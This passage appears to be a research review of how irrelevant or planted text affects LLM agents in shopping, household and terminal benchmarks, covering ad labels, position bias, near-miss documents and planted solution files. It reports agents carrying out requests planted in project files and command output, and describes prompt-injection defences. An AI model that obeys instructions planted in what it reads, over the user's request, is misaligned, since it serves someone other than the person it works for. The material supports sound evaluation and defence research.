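| "Sponsored", text | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| "Overall Pick", screenshot | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Overall Pick", text | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |

All three models avoided sponsored products to some extent. The label was random and carried no information about the product, so an agent that avoids sponsored products will also miss the right one when it is sponsored. This habit would improve an agent's score on a test that puts sponsored labels only on wrong products.

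In five of the six comparisons, the label had a larger effect in text than in the screenshot. This may be because a label in a text list is as prominent as the price, while on a web page it is only a small badge.

Position also affects which products agents choose in text environments. Moving a product from last to first place in the list made Claude Sonnet 4 about seven times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling Claude to ignore position only reduced the weight of first place from 2.01 to 1.95.

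A clearer request helped more. When the prompt also told the agent that the user was price sensitive, the weight of first place fell from 1.08 to 0.04 for GPT-4.1 and from 2.01 to 1.15 for Claude. The effect of "Overall Pick" almost disappeared for GPT-4.1. In another test, which used screenshots, only one of the eight products met a stated budget, colour or brand, and the newest models chose it almost every time. WebShop requests are specific too, so labels and positions probably have less influence there than in the main experiment, where the agent had little else to base its choice on. But a WebShop agent has to check several requirements on different pages, and a label could still affect which products it opens.

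### Evidence or distraction?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of promotional text in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. The agent read two product pages from a simulated shop, as simplified HTML without images, and put one product in the cart. The researchers added one of ten sentences below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", and ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each.

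The added sentences shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. A lower price shifted them by 9.4 points, a higher rating by 5, and the order of the products by 4. The effects on agents were often several times as large and sometimes exceeded 90 points.

A large effect can be reasonable, though. An agent that always buys the cheaper of two similar products responds to price as strongly as possible, and many users would want that. A sensible shopper would also care about several of the added sentences, including "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the warning that a product cannot be returned. The order of the products, however, gives the agent no information about them, because the researchers randomised it.

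Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, separate information from presentation more carefully. They give a model text descriptions of two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add a promotional sentence to one. Then they raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. If this happens at a 10% higher price, the sentence is worth 10% of the original price to the model. Each product has the sentence equally often and appears first equally often.

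This method reveals differences that choice rates alone don't show. Six of the tested variations won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the extra amount agents would pay for them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Distractor tests can have the same problem. Two advertisements may both leave the success rate near 100% even though one is much more tempting, and the difference may only show up in harder tasks.

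The most informative comparison is between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both report the same fact, so any preference between them is due to wording alone. Buecheler and colleagues found that this difference in wording had one of the largest price values in their study. "Recommended by audio experts", by contrast, might be true and useful, so a preference for a product with that label could be reasonable.

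The table sorts the main cues by the information they give a shopper and by whether they affect the WebShop reward, which depends only on the request.

| Cue | What it tells a shopper | Does it affect the WebShop reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Random position or order | Nothing | No |
| Same fact in different words | Nothing new | No |
| "Sponsored" | The seller paid for placement | No |
| "Best seller" or expert recommendation | Possibly something about quality | No |
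| Rating and number of reviews | Other buyers' experience | No |
| Price | What the user will pay | Only through the price limit |
| Size, colour or another requested feature | Whether the product fits the request | Yes |

The same label can therefore be a distractor in WebShop and useful evidence in a real shop. In both settings, a "best seller" label on a shirt in the wrong size doesn't change which purchase is best. If two shirts both meet the request, choosing the best seller is harmless in WebShop and perhaps wise in a real shop. Position in the search results is more complicated because search engines usually put better matches first, so an agent has good reason to start at the top unless the tester has shuffled the results.

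### Advertisements in WebShop itself

Nobody appears to have published WebShop success rates with and without added advertisements. Liu and colleagues added advertisements only in training. The shop in LoWAgent is the closest substitute with whole tasks, but its pop-ups block the page. The labels in Allouah and colleagues' experiment don't block anything, but most of the experiment gives the agent no specific request, so there is no right answer.

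A direct test could show the same unsuitable jacket either as a text-only advertisement in the search results or as a real product with a page and a "Buy" button. The tester would check that buying the real product would not earn the full reward, then count purchases of the jacket, visits to its page and the steps each agent needed to finish. The tester could also shuffle the jacket's position, so that a preference for the first result is not mistaken for a response to the advertisement, and add the "Sponsored" label to some suitable products to see whether the agent avoids everything with that label.

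## Which distractors do the most harm

Household and shopping tests rarely vary one property of a distractor at a time. Experiments with terminal agents, tool-using agents and question answering do so more often, but their distractors tend to be longer or more demanding than a mention of an irrelevant object, such as a dusty jug.

### Requests that seem relevant

A terminal agent types commands into a computer's text console, for example to repair a program. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 tasks for such agents. They moved necessary information from each instruction to a place where the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program file. They put a distractor, a request unrelated to the user's goal, next to this cue. In one task, the user wants to recover data from a damaged database. The cue describes the damage and gives the number of records,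 and the distractor asks the agent to save the operating system's version number to a file.

Each distractor carries a unique code and asks for something that leaves a trace, such as a new file, so the researchers can check both whether the agent read it and whether the agent acted on it. They define resistance as

$$R = 1 - \Pr(\text{agent carries out the distractor} \mid \text{agent has read it})$$

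An agent that reads 80 distractors and carries out 40 has a resistance of 50%. Distractors that the agent never comes across don't count.

To vary relevance, the researchers wrote three versions of each distractor, with the same request but different reasons for it. In one task, the user has lost recent changes to a personal website, and the distractor is a request for a list of the installed Python packages. The reason given is a general policy in the first version, troubleshooting in this project in the second, and restoring the lost changes in the third. MiniMax-M2.7's resistance fell from 88% for distractors unrelated to the task to 68% for those that matched the workspace and 50% for those that matched the task. Qwen3.6-35B showed the same trend.

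The requested action is equally useless in all three versions, so the agents were responding to the stated reason. Tone may also matter, since in the published example the unrelated version reads like a demand and the others read like polite requests.

These distractors prompt the agent to act, whereas a sentence about a greasy thermos only describes something. They resemble planted instructions, except that they add to the agent's work instead of replacing its goal. Obeying them can even be sensible, because project files often contain rules that anyone working on the project should follow. The percentages therefore probably don't apply to household objects, but the ranking might, because passive descriptions can also seem more or less connected to the task.

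Agents that obeyed a distractor usually did the user's task as well. In the database task, GPT-5.5 treated the distractor's request for an extra file as an additional requirement, while Claude Opus 4.7 ignored it because it did not come from the user. Creating the file does not break the task, so the success rate alone would not show this behaviour.

### Useful neighbours and different surfaces

Agents are more likely to act on a distractor when it appears beside a useful cue. When Mavali and colleagues removed the cue and left only the distractor, MiniMax-M2.7's resistance to workspace-related distractors rose from 67.8% to 76.6%, and Qwen3.6-35B's rose from 56.5% to 75.7%. The cue made these agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry out the distractor. The researchers think distractors gain credibility from the useful text around them. However, removing the cue also removes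 information the agent needs, which may change its behaviour in other ways.

The ten agents in the study carried out 66.2% of the distractors they read in command output, 52.5% of those in program comments and 72.8% of those in data files. They carried out only 10.8% of those in images, videos and other binary files, perhaps because they could not reliably make out the text there. Mavali and colleagues conclude that location alone does not determine whether agents comply. The tasks and distractors also differ between locations, so the gap between comments and data files may have little to do with location.

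### Random text and near-misses

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares types of distractor more directly. It uses 2,766 questions and tasks from 11 existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment (including social bias), and customer service with tools. Each item appears in four versions: clean, with random documents, with unrelated chat histories, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles useful information but does not help.

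The table gives the fall in each model's average score relative to the clean version. All seven models are from 2025.

| Model | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
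| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

Near-misses did the most harm to every model, but the largest figures exaggerate the damage. Lee and colleagues use harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down. The small Llama model's 80.6% fall is due in large part to one test, on which its score dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%.

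The two customer-service tests are the closest to agent environments, but their results differ. In the retail test, near-misses were the most harmful distractor for all seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 without distractors, 70.4 with random documents, 40.0 with unrelated chats and 25.2 with near-misses. In the airline test, near-misses were the most harmful for only two models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.0 with near-misses but 40.0 with either random documents or unrelated chats.

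Lee and colleagues also report that random distractors are enough to cause misaligned behaviour. They cite falls on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But in their results table, both low scores are for near-misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0.

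Some near-misses may also contain misleading information. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the near-misses, and the researchers had a model check that each one left the correct answer unchanged. The instructions for this check call a distractor an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice test, but the distractors are long documents, so the check may have missed some unsuitable ones.

Irrelevant distractors sometimes do more harm than relevant ones. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted sentences between the facts of simple stories, some taken from novels and others written in the same plain form as the facts. An agent that searched its stored text for relevant passages did worst with the sentences from novels, because it retrieved them more often. For an agent that read everything, the kind of sentence made little difference. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved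 answers. The effect of a distractor therefore depends partly on how the system selects what to read.

### Length and number

Most distractors in Lee and colleagues' tests are longer than 12,000 tokens. At its highest published setting, the ALFWorld recipe adds about 300 tokens to an observation. Even the text it adds over a whole episode would often be shorter than one of these distractors.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, adding 30,000 tokens of whitespace lowered a small Llama model's scores by 7% to 48%, depending on the task. To separate the effect of distractor type from that of length, Lee and colleagues mixed several types and shortened each distractor to keep the total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single type, and the mixture of all three did the most. Mixtures that included near-misses did more harm than the one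 that didn't. At these lengths, the content of the distractors matters as well as their total length.

Newer models respond differently to the length of distractors. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added between 10 and 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words to exam questions. Longer additions generally made answers less stable, though average accuracy sometimes hid this because some answers became right while others became wrong. On one measure, GPT-5.4 kept getting worse up to 10,000 tokens, whereas GPT-5.5 levelled off after 100. For a model like GPT-5.5, whether there are any distractors may matter more than how many there are.

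### Longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the two texts were. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model examines a similar text to see whether it is useful. But the groups mix all three types of distractor, so part of this trend may just be the difference between random text and near-misses. In contrast, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context made models reason less than they did when the same problem stood alone.

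More reasoning did not protect the models from near-misses. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and ordered them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were better on some tests, including the retail one, but with near-misses they were worse on every test and for every model in this comparison. This does not prove that extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more.

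*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives stronger evidence because some of its experiments controlled how much the models reasoned. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate on simple counting questions with distracting details when they reasoned for longer. But adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for OpenAI's o3. The proposed explanation is that the questions resemble famous hard puzzles, but many distractors hide the resemblance, so the model answers the easy question.

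### Agents with tools

Lee and colleagues gave models tools such as document search and a calculator and let them work in several steps. The tools raised scores when there were no distractors, but with any of the three types of distractor, the agent did worse than the same model without tools, even though it could look things up and correct its mistakes. The researchers suggest that agents trust tool results too readily and that early mistakes carry over into later steps, but they did not test these explanations separately.

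In other studies, distractors mainly made agents take extra steps. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) added irrelevant records to the information agents could consult. When the agents had all the evidence they needed, a DeepSeek agent made 1.65 more information requests per case on average and a GLM agent made 0.67 more. A Qwen agent's increase of 0.33 could have been due to chance. The DeepSeek and GLM agents became only two or three percentage points less likely to go on to act.

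*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) tests distractors that are closer to the invented objects in ALFWorld. Its researchers replaced part of an agent's summary of the current situation with made-up facts about things that don't exist in its world, keeping the length and format the same. The agent made 3 to 23 more retrieval steps in each of 20 paired runs, while the number of steps that carried out the task stayed the same. It also retrieved 18% more than an agent with no summary, so losing the real facts can't explain the whole increase. However, the agent may have been checking contradictions in the invented facts rather than reacting to their irrelevance.

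### A reward for finding the useful part

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for its final answer, so a correct guess earns as much as an answer based on the right document among the distractors. Lee and colleagues' Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a second reward, for which the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this passage with a reference text and gives the reward if they match.

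The training questions come with distractors, hints that contain useful background, both, or neither. The table shows average scores on the versions with near-misses.

| Model | No extra training | Reward for the answer | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points in each case. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. Changing the prompts had mixed effects, and fine-tuning the models on example answers usually lowered their scores. RARE also reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors during training and raised scores on questions without distractors.

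This method requires someone to know which information is useful. A household simulator could identify it in some cases, such as when the useful information is the line in an observation that mentions the lettuce. This would be harder when the useful information is that a cabinet is empty.

### Does ability protect an agent?

Lee and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen3 with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Distractors generally harmed the larger versions less. The clearest improvement was between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the versions with 14 and 32 billion were affected almost equally.

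*AgentNoiseBench* compares a wider range of models. Its researchers listed common problems from records of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory requests, tool noise includes errors and missing data, and both include redundant information. A language model adds this noise to existing tasks. The researchers repeatedly rewrote its instructions to make a strong reference agent, such as o3, fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then tested every agent with noise from the same generator, running each task four times.

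An episode counts as a success only if the agent reaches the right result without being misled by noise along the way. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. The table shows scores on τ²-bench, a customer-service test which has a maximum score of 1. The last column shows the relative fall in score with tool noise.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
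| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without reasoning | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 32% |
| o3, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 46% |

Qwen3-Max had the best clean score but lost a larger share of it than o3 did. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are only weakly related. They also report that models that reason before acting are less robust in most scenarios, because they invent elaborate explanations for the noise.

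Their main scores don't support this second claim very well. With tool noise on τ²-bench, models lost an average of 31% with reasoning and 38% without. On VitaBench, which covers deliveries and other services, they lost 21% with reasoning and 26% without. The reasoning models lost more only in the search tasks, at 22% against 18%. Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat when agents had to act over many steps, unlike in Lee and colleagues' results with near-misses.

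Redundant tool output, such as timestamps and log numbers in a flight record, is the kind of noise that comes closest to distraction. In the retail tasks it lowered scores by 5 to 8 points, compared with 15 to 24 points for misleading remarks. One such remark is that passengers on similar routes can often take extra bags for free, which an agent might reasonably believe. These figures are rough, because some of the detailed tables look faulty. In one set of tasks, for example, every score with redundant tool output is identical to the score without noise.

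AgentNoiseBench also varied when the noise appeared. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or the end. The researchers suggest that agents readily build new information into their plans in the middle of a task, but are cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end.

Terminal agents with similar ability can differ widely in resistance. GPT-5.5 completed 73% of the original tasks and had a resistance of 27%, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 70% and had a resistance of 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest resistance, at 12%, although it was far from the weakest agent. Across all ten agents, the correlation between success on the original tasks and resistance is about 0.2. Without Claude Opus 4.7 it is about −0.5, so ten agents are too few to establish a general trend. Differences in how developers train models to treat requests found in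 files may matter more here than general ability.

### What to expect from jugs, advertisements and leaking pipes

No experiment has compared the three kinds of text in Liu and colleagues' recipe, so the following predictions are inferences from other settings.

Random household objects will probably slow an agent by a few steps more often than they make it fail. They contain no requests and most are unrelated to the goal, but they fit the setting and appear among useful sentences throughout the episode. The study with invented facts suggests that an agent might check some of them. The harm should grow when an invented object is of the same type as the target or a similar type, though an object of the same type may no longer be irrelevant.

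Labelled advertisements should do less harm, at least to agents that understand the label. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), filler marked as irrelevant lengthened each item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed broadly similar. However, an advertisement urging the reader to buy thermal layers invites an action and may seem relevant to an agent shopping for clothes. An unlabelled product that meets all but one of the requirements would be a much harder test.

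Unreachable places in Sokoban should be the easiest distractors to ignore, since they are labelled unreachable and none suggests a move. This prediction is also the least certain, because the added lines contain coordinates, as the real lines do, and an agent that confuses two positions may make a push it can't undo.

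## What a score under distraction shows

If adding irrelevant text lowers an agent's score only slightly, there are two possible explanations. The agent may have read everything, picked out what mattered for its goal and ignored the rest, in which case it should also cope with clutter it hasn't been tested on. Or it may barely read its observations, so irrelevant text can't mislead it, but it would also miss useful facts.

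### Two agents with the same distraction cost

Suppose two agents each play 100 household games where they must clean a bowl and put it away. Normally the bowl is in one of the cabinets. One agent, which we'll call selective, reads what each place contains and takes the bowl when it finds one. The other, which we'll call inattentive, goes from cabinet to cabinet and tries to take a bowl at each, regardless of what it observes.

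The tester then makes two changes, one at a time. The first adds ten sentences about irrelevant objects to every observation. The second moves the bowl to the dining table. The selective agent sees no bowl in the cabinets and looks elsewhere, while the inattentive agent keeps trying the cabinets and rarely reaches the table before it runs out of steps.

| | Selective agent | Inattentive agent |
|---|---|---|
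| Games won, clean | 90 | 90 |
| Games won, irrelevant objects added | 88 | 88 |
| Games won, bowl moved | 84 | 12 |
| Distraction cost | 2 points | 2 points |
| Drop after the relevant change | 6 points | 78 points |

A tester who ran only the first two conditions could not tell these agents apart. Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

$$\frac{P(\text{selective} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{inattentive} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{selective})}{P(\text{inattentive})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{selective})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{inattentive})}$$

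If 90% of selective agents and 95% of inattentive ones would show a drop in score this small, the last fraction is about 0.95, and the result is very weak evidence against selection. If 90% of selective agents but only 10% of inattentive ones would find the moved bowl, finding it multiplies the odds that the agent is selective by 9. A tester who starts at even odds and sees both results should be about 90% confident that the agent is selective, provided the two results are independent within each type of agent.

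This matters only if real agents are inattentive. One example is the trained 7B agent that Chen and Chen tested, which still won three-quarters of its unseen games when every observation was blank. Two other studies suggest that the problem is common.

### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu and colleagues studied inattention to the goal by replacing every copy of the task description with "xxxx" in 400 moments from recorded episodes, 150 each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. They left the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. They prompted five models to think first and then either act or ask the user a question, and collected ten answers from each model per moment.

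GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 94.6% of its responses in WebShop and 81.3% in ALFWorld. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, acted in 99.2% of its WebShop responses. How often GPT-5.6-Sol acted depended on whether the situation suggested a next step, such as opening a safe after walking up to it with a cellphone.

| Environment | Acted, next step suggested | Acted, choice still open |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% |
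| ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 100% | 89.2% |

Some models wrote that the task was missing but kept acting. In one WebShop episode, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a curtain page. It wrote that it had no stated goal, inferred from its earlier click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions.

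This is more reasonable than it looks, because the earlier steps in the history came from an agent that knew the goal and are therefore evidence of that goal. Opening a safe also takes little effort and is easy to undo. A purchase ends the episode, though, so a careful agent would ask before making one.

Agents can fail a task because they don't ask for missing information. Liu and colleagues tested this on whole episodes by leaving out or garbling part of the task and letting the agent ask for it. In ALFWorld, where they cut descriptions down to keywords such as "kettle shelf", GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, since the keywords were usually enough. In ScienceWorld, where the missing part could be the rule for which box to choose, it fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. In 62 episodes, the model succeeded with the full task but failed with the incomplete one, and in 59 of these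 it never asked for the missing information.

These results concern missing or damaged goals. To find out whether agents use a complete goal, the researchers kept the situation fixed and swapped in a different task, for which the recorded action was wrong. If the recorded action selects blue and the new task is to select red, an agent that still selects blue is following the situation instead of the task. They ran this test on seven models at several stages of fine-tuning on example episodes. From the start to the end of fine-tuning, the share of responses that repeated the recorded action rose in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B.

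Part of this rise may occur because untrained models seldom choose the recorded actions. However, Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3.5% after 20 training updates and kept rising until the last measurement, at 800 updates. In one test after a variant of this training, the model correctly restated its task of putting two cellphones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

During the same training, the models' attention to the task description fell, while their attention to the current observation rose. Attention here means the weight a model's calculations give to each piece of the input as it writes its response. It is an imperfect measure of how much the model uses the task description, because later parts of the prompt can also carry information about the task, but the changes are consistent with the results of the swapped tasks.

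So these agents read the page but did not check it closely enough against the goal. An agent like this could pass a distractor test without judging the distractor irrelevant, because something like a dusty jug suggests no next step. A distractor that does suggest a next step could harm its performance much more.

### Ignoring a complete solution

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use unexpected but highly relevant information. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (tasks in a text console), SWE-Bench (real software faults to repair) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the solution was available through an extra command whose help text said it returns the complete solution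 to the task.

The researchers counted how often the solution's name or description appeared in the agent's context, and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested the solution. The table gives both counts as shares of all attempts. The researchers tested a version of Command A that they had fine-tuned on console tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
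| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

The planted solutions could have helped the agents. Without one, gpt-oss-120b completed only 40.5% of AppWorld tasks, and with one it completed 43.1%. An agent that ignores the solution to its own task would probably also ignore an irrelevant object, such as an invented thermos, and would therefore score as robust on a distractor test.

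Stronger models are now available and may do better than these. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11.1% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.1% at its highest.

### Good reasons to ignore things

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because it suspects a trap or considers using the solution cheating. Engländer and colleagues used a model to check for such reasons in what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each time they saw a solution. The checking model found no case of suspicion. The agent said it preferred its own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In at least half of the cases, and nearly all on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution.

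That is fairly good evidence against deliberate refusal, though a model doesn't always write down its reasons. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the file on Terminal-Bench, the researchers added a message asking it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. Its use of the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When they told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of attempts. An agent that firmly objected to using a solution it had found would presumably have refused more often, although an explicit instruction also gives it permission.

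AppWorld's very low figures have a less worrying explanation. In one published example, the task is to send a phone message, and the help text lists the solution command among apps for shopping, email, music and phone calls. The agent opens the phone app right away. Picking the item that matches the task and skipping the rest is the behavior that scores well on a distractor test. Selecting by topic works well for ignoring ordinary clutter, but it fails when the useful item is one the agent didn't expect.

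An inattentive agent can also perform well enough. Chen and Chen's Patrol script checks one fact per stop and wins every unseen ALFWorld game, so reading more would gain it nothing there. Chen and Chen warn that testers could use the paper's results to dismiss agents whose reliance on the action list does no harm in practice. Inattentive habits can even raise success. When Engländer and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated file-editing tool, the agents became less likely to use a planted solution they had seen. With the tool, one fine-tuned agent's use of the solution fell from 11.1% to 5.4%, while its success rate on the original SWE-Bench rose from 23.2% to 34.2%.

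The settings that produced the most curiosity also produced the best ordinary performance among the prompts compared, but not among the tools, so the researchers' broader claim that the two go together doesn't fully hold. Someone who will use an agent only in kitchens like those in its training may reasonably not care whether it reads the thermos. But the small drop in score under distraction would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the agent will manage in unfamiliar places, where its routine may not work.

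### Losses that cancel out

A small cost can also hide a large effect on individual tasks. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, this happened to exam questions with 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words added. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in a model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. Then

$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

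Gains on some questions offset losses on others in the average score, but not in the instability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3.0 points on average, but its instability was 11.3 points, and it lost 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was much steadier. Its average changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four tests, and it lost 4.3 to 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

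Random variation inflates both figures. Instability uses absolute values, so random increases and decreases don't cancel, and picking out the worst tenth selects for bad luck. The researchers estimated how large each figure would be if the added text had no effect, and subtracted that estimate. An agent tester can make the same estimate from repeated runs without the added text. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on two of the tests the average correlation between models was zero, so a tester can't solve the problem by removing a few sensitive questions.

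Weak agents can look robust because their scores have little room to fall. GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of one very hard exam right, so irrelevant text could have lowered its score by at most 3.8 points. Similarly, Chen and Chen's untrained 1.5B agent won 3% of unseen ALFWorld games, so its score could have dropped by at most 3 points. Any drop under distraction should therefore be reported alongside the agent's success rate without distractions.

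### What a large cost can mean

A large drop in score suggests that the added text affected the agent's decisions, but it doesn't show that the agent mistook the text for something useful. The pseudo-words in *The Illusion of Robustness* mean nothing, yet they lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of one test. The added length may account for some losses like this, and a neutral-filler condition would show whether it does.

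Unfamiliar wording is another possible cause of a lower score, especially for an agent trained on ALFWorld's templates. The tester can check by adding an invented item, such as a thermos, to the environment's usual list of what is on the counter. If the score no longer drops, the agent had trouble with the format, and a little practice with varied text might fix it.

The added text may also mislead, like the false location hints that Chen and Chen gave their agents. If a tester counted the resulting drop in success as distraction, an agent that ignored all hints would score better, even though true hints raised every agent's success.

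### Pairing irrelevant edits with relevant ones

Testers can address most of these problems by pairing each edit that should leave the agent's action unchanged with a similar edit that should change it, and reporting both results. An agent that ignores everything will pass on all the irrelevant edits but fail on all the relevant ones.

A model can be better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at responding to relevant ones. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) gave four language models a fixed set of robot actions and changed only the instruction. "Decision invariance" is the share of pairs in which a model chooses correctly both before and after a rewording that keeps the meaning. "Decision sensitivity" is the same measure for changes that require a different action. All four models scored higher on invariance. GLM-5 scored 96.1% on invariance and 84.3% on sensitivity,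 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.7% and 47.1%.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited the evidence instead of the instruction, which is closer to a distractor test. Their agent searches documents to answer questions. One example question is where the founder of the Cedar Museum was born, and the evidence is that Mara Lin founded the museum and was born in Bellhaven. If the tester deletes the birthplace, the agent should reply that the evidence is insufficient. Their agent did, but a comparison agent still answered "Bellhaven". On 300 pairs for each kind of edit, their agent responded correctly to 92.2% of paraphrases but only 69.4% of edits that changed the facts.

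Tests that use only irrelevant texts can reward the wrong methods. In *CUB*, by Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), models answer questions using a retrieved text, which may be irrelevant. When it is, an answer counts as right if it matches the one the model gives without any text, so a model that never read the texts would score 100% on these questions. The researchers compared seven techniques for improving how models use retrieved texts and found none that handled both relevant and irrelevant ones well. On one set of simple facts, a technique that checks each text for relevance brought a version of Qwen2.5-32B to 100% with irrelevant texts but only 60.3% with relevant ones. Better prompts for another version gave 80.7% with irrelevant texts and 100% with relevant ones.

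A similar trade-off appears with agents. Mavali and colleagues place a needed cue next to an unrelated request and multiply two scores. The first is the share of tasks the agent solves after seeing the cue, among those it can solve with full instructions. The second is its resistance to the unrelated request. GPT-5.5 had the highest cue score, 85%, but its combined score was only 23% because its resistance was low. Claude Opus 4.7 had a cue score of 77% and a combined score of 72%.

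They also tested six defences designed to stop agents from obeying planted instructions. One uses a second model to clean up everything the agent reads. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the unrelated request from 65% to 3%, but it also deleted the cues, so the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1%. Another defence, Task Shield, cut unrelated actions to 7% and kept task success at 33%, but it did not work as well with the other two models they tested.

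Suppose the dining table in a household test holds a cup and a plate. The irrelevant edit adds a thermos to the list of objects on the table, and the relevant edit adds the bowl the agent is looking for. Both additions have about the same length and the same form and position, so a difference in the agent's response must come from what the words mean. The tester has to put the bowl on the table in the simulator too, because a bowl that exists only in the text would be a false lead. In WebShop, the irrelevant edit could add a delivery time to a product page, and the relevant edit could remove the requested colour from the product's options.

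The tester should then count the pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. If it succeeds in a share $a$ of the irrelevant versions and a share $b$ of the relevant ones, the share $J$ in which it gets both right lies in the range

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le J \le \min(a, b)$$

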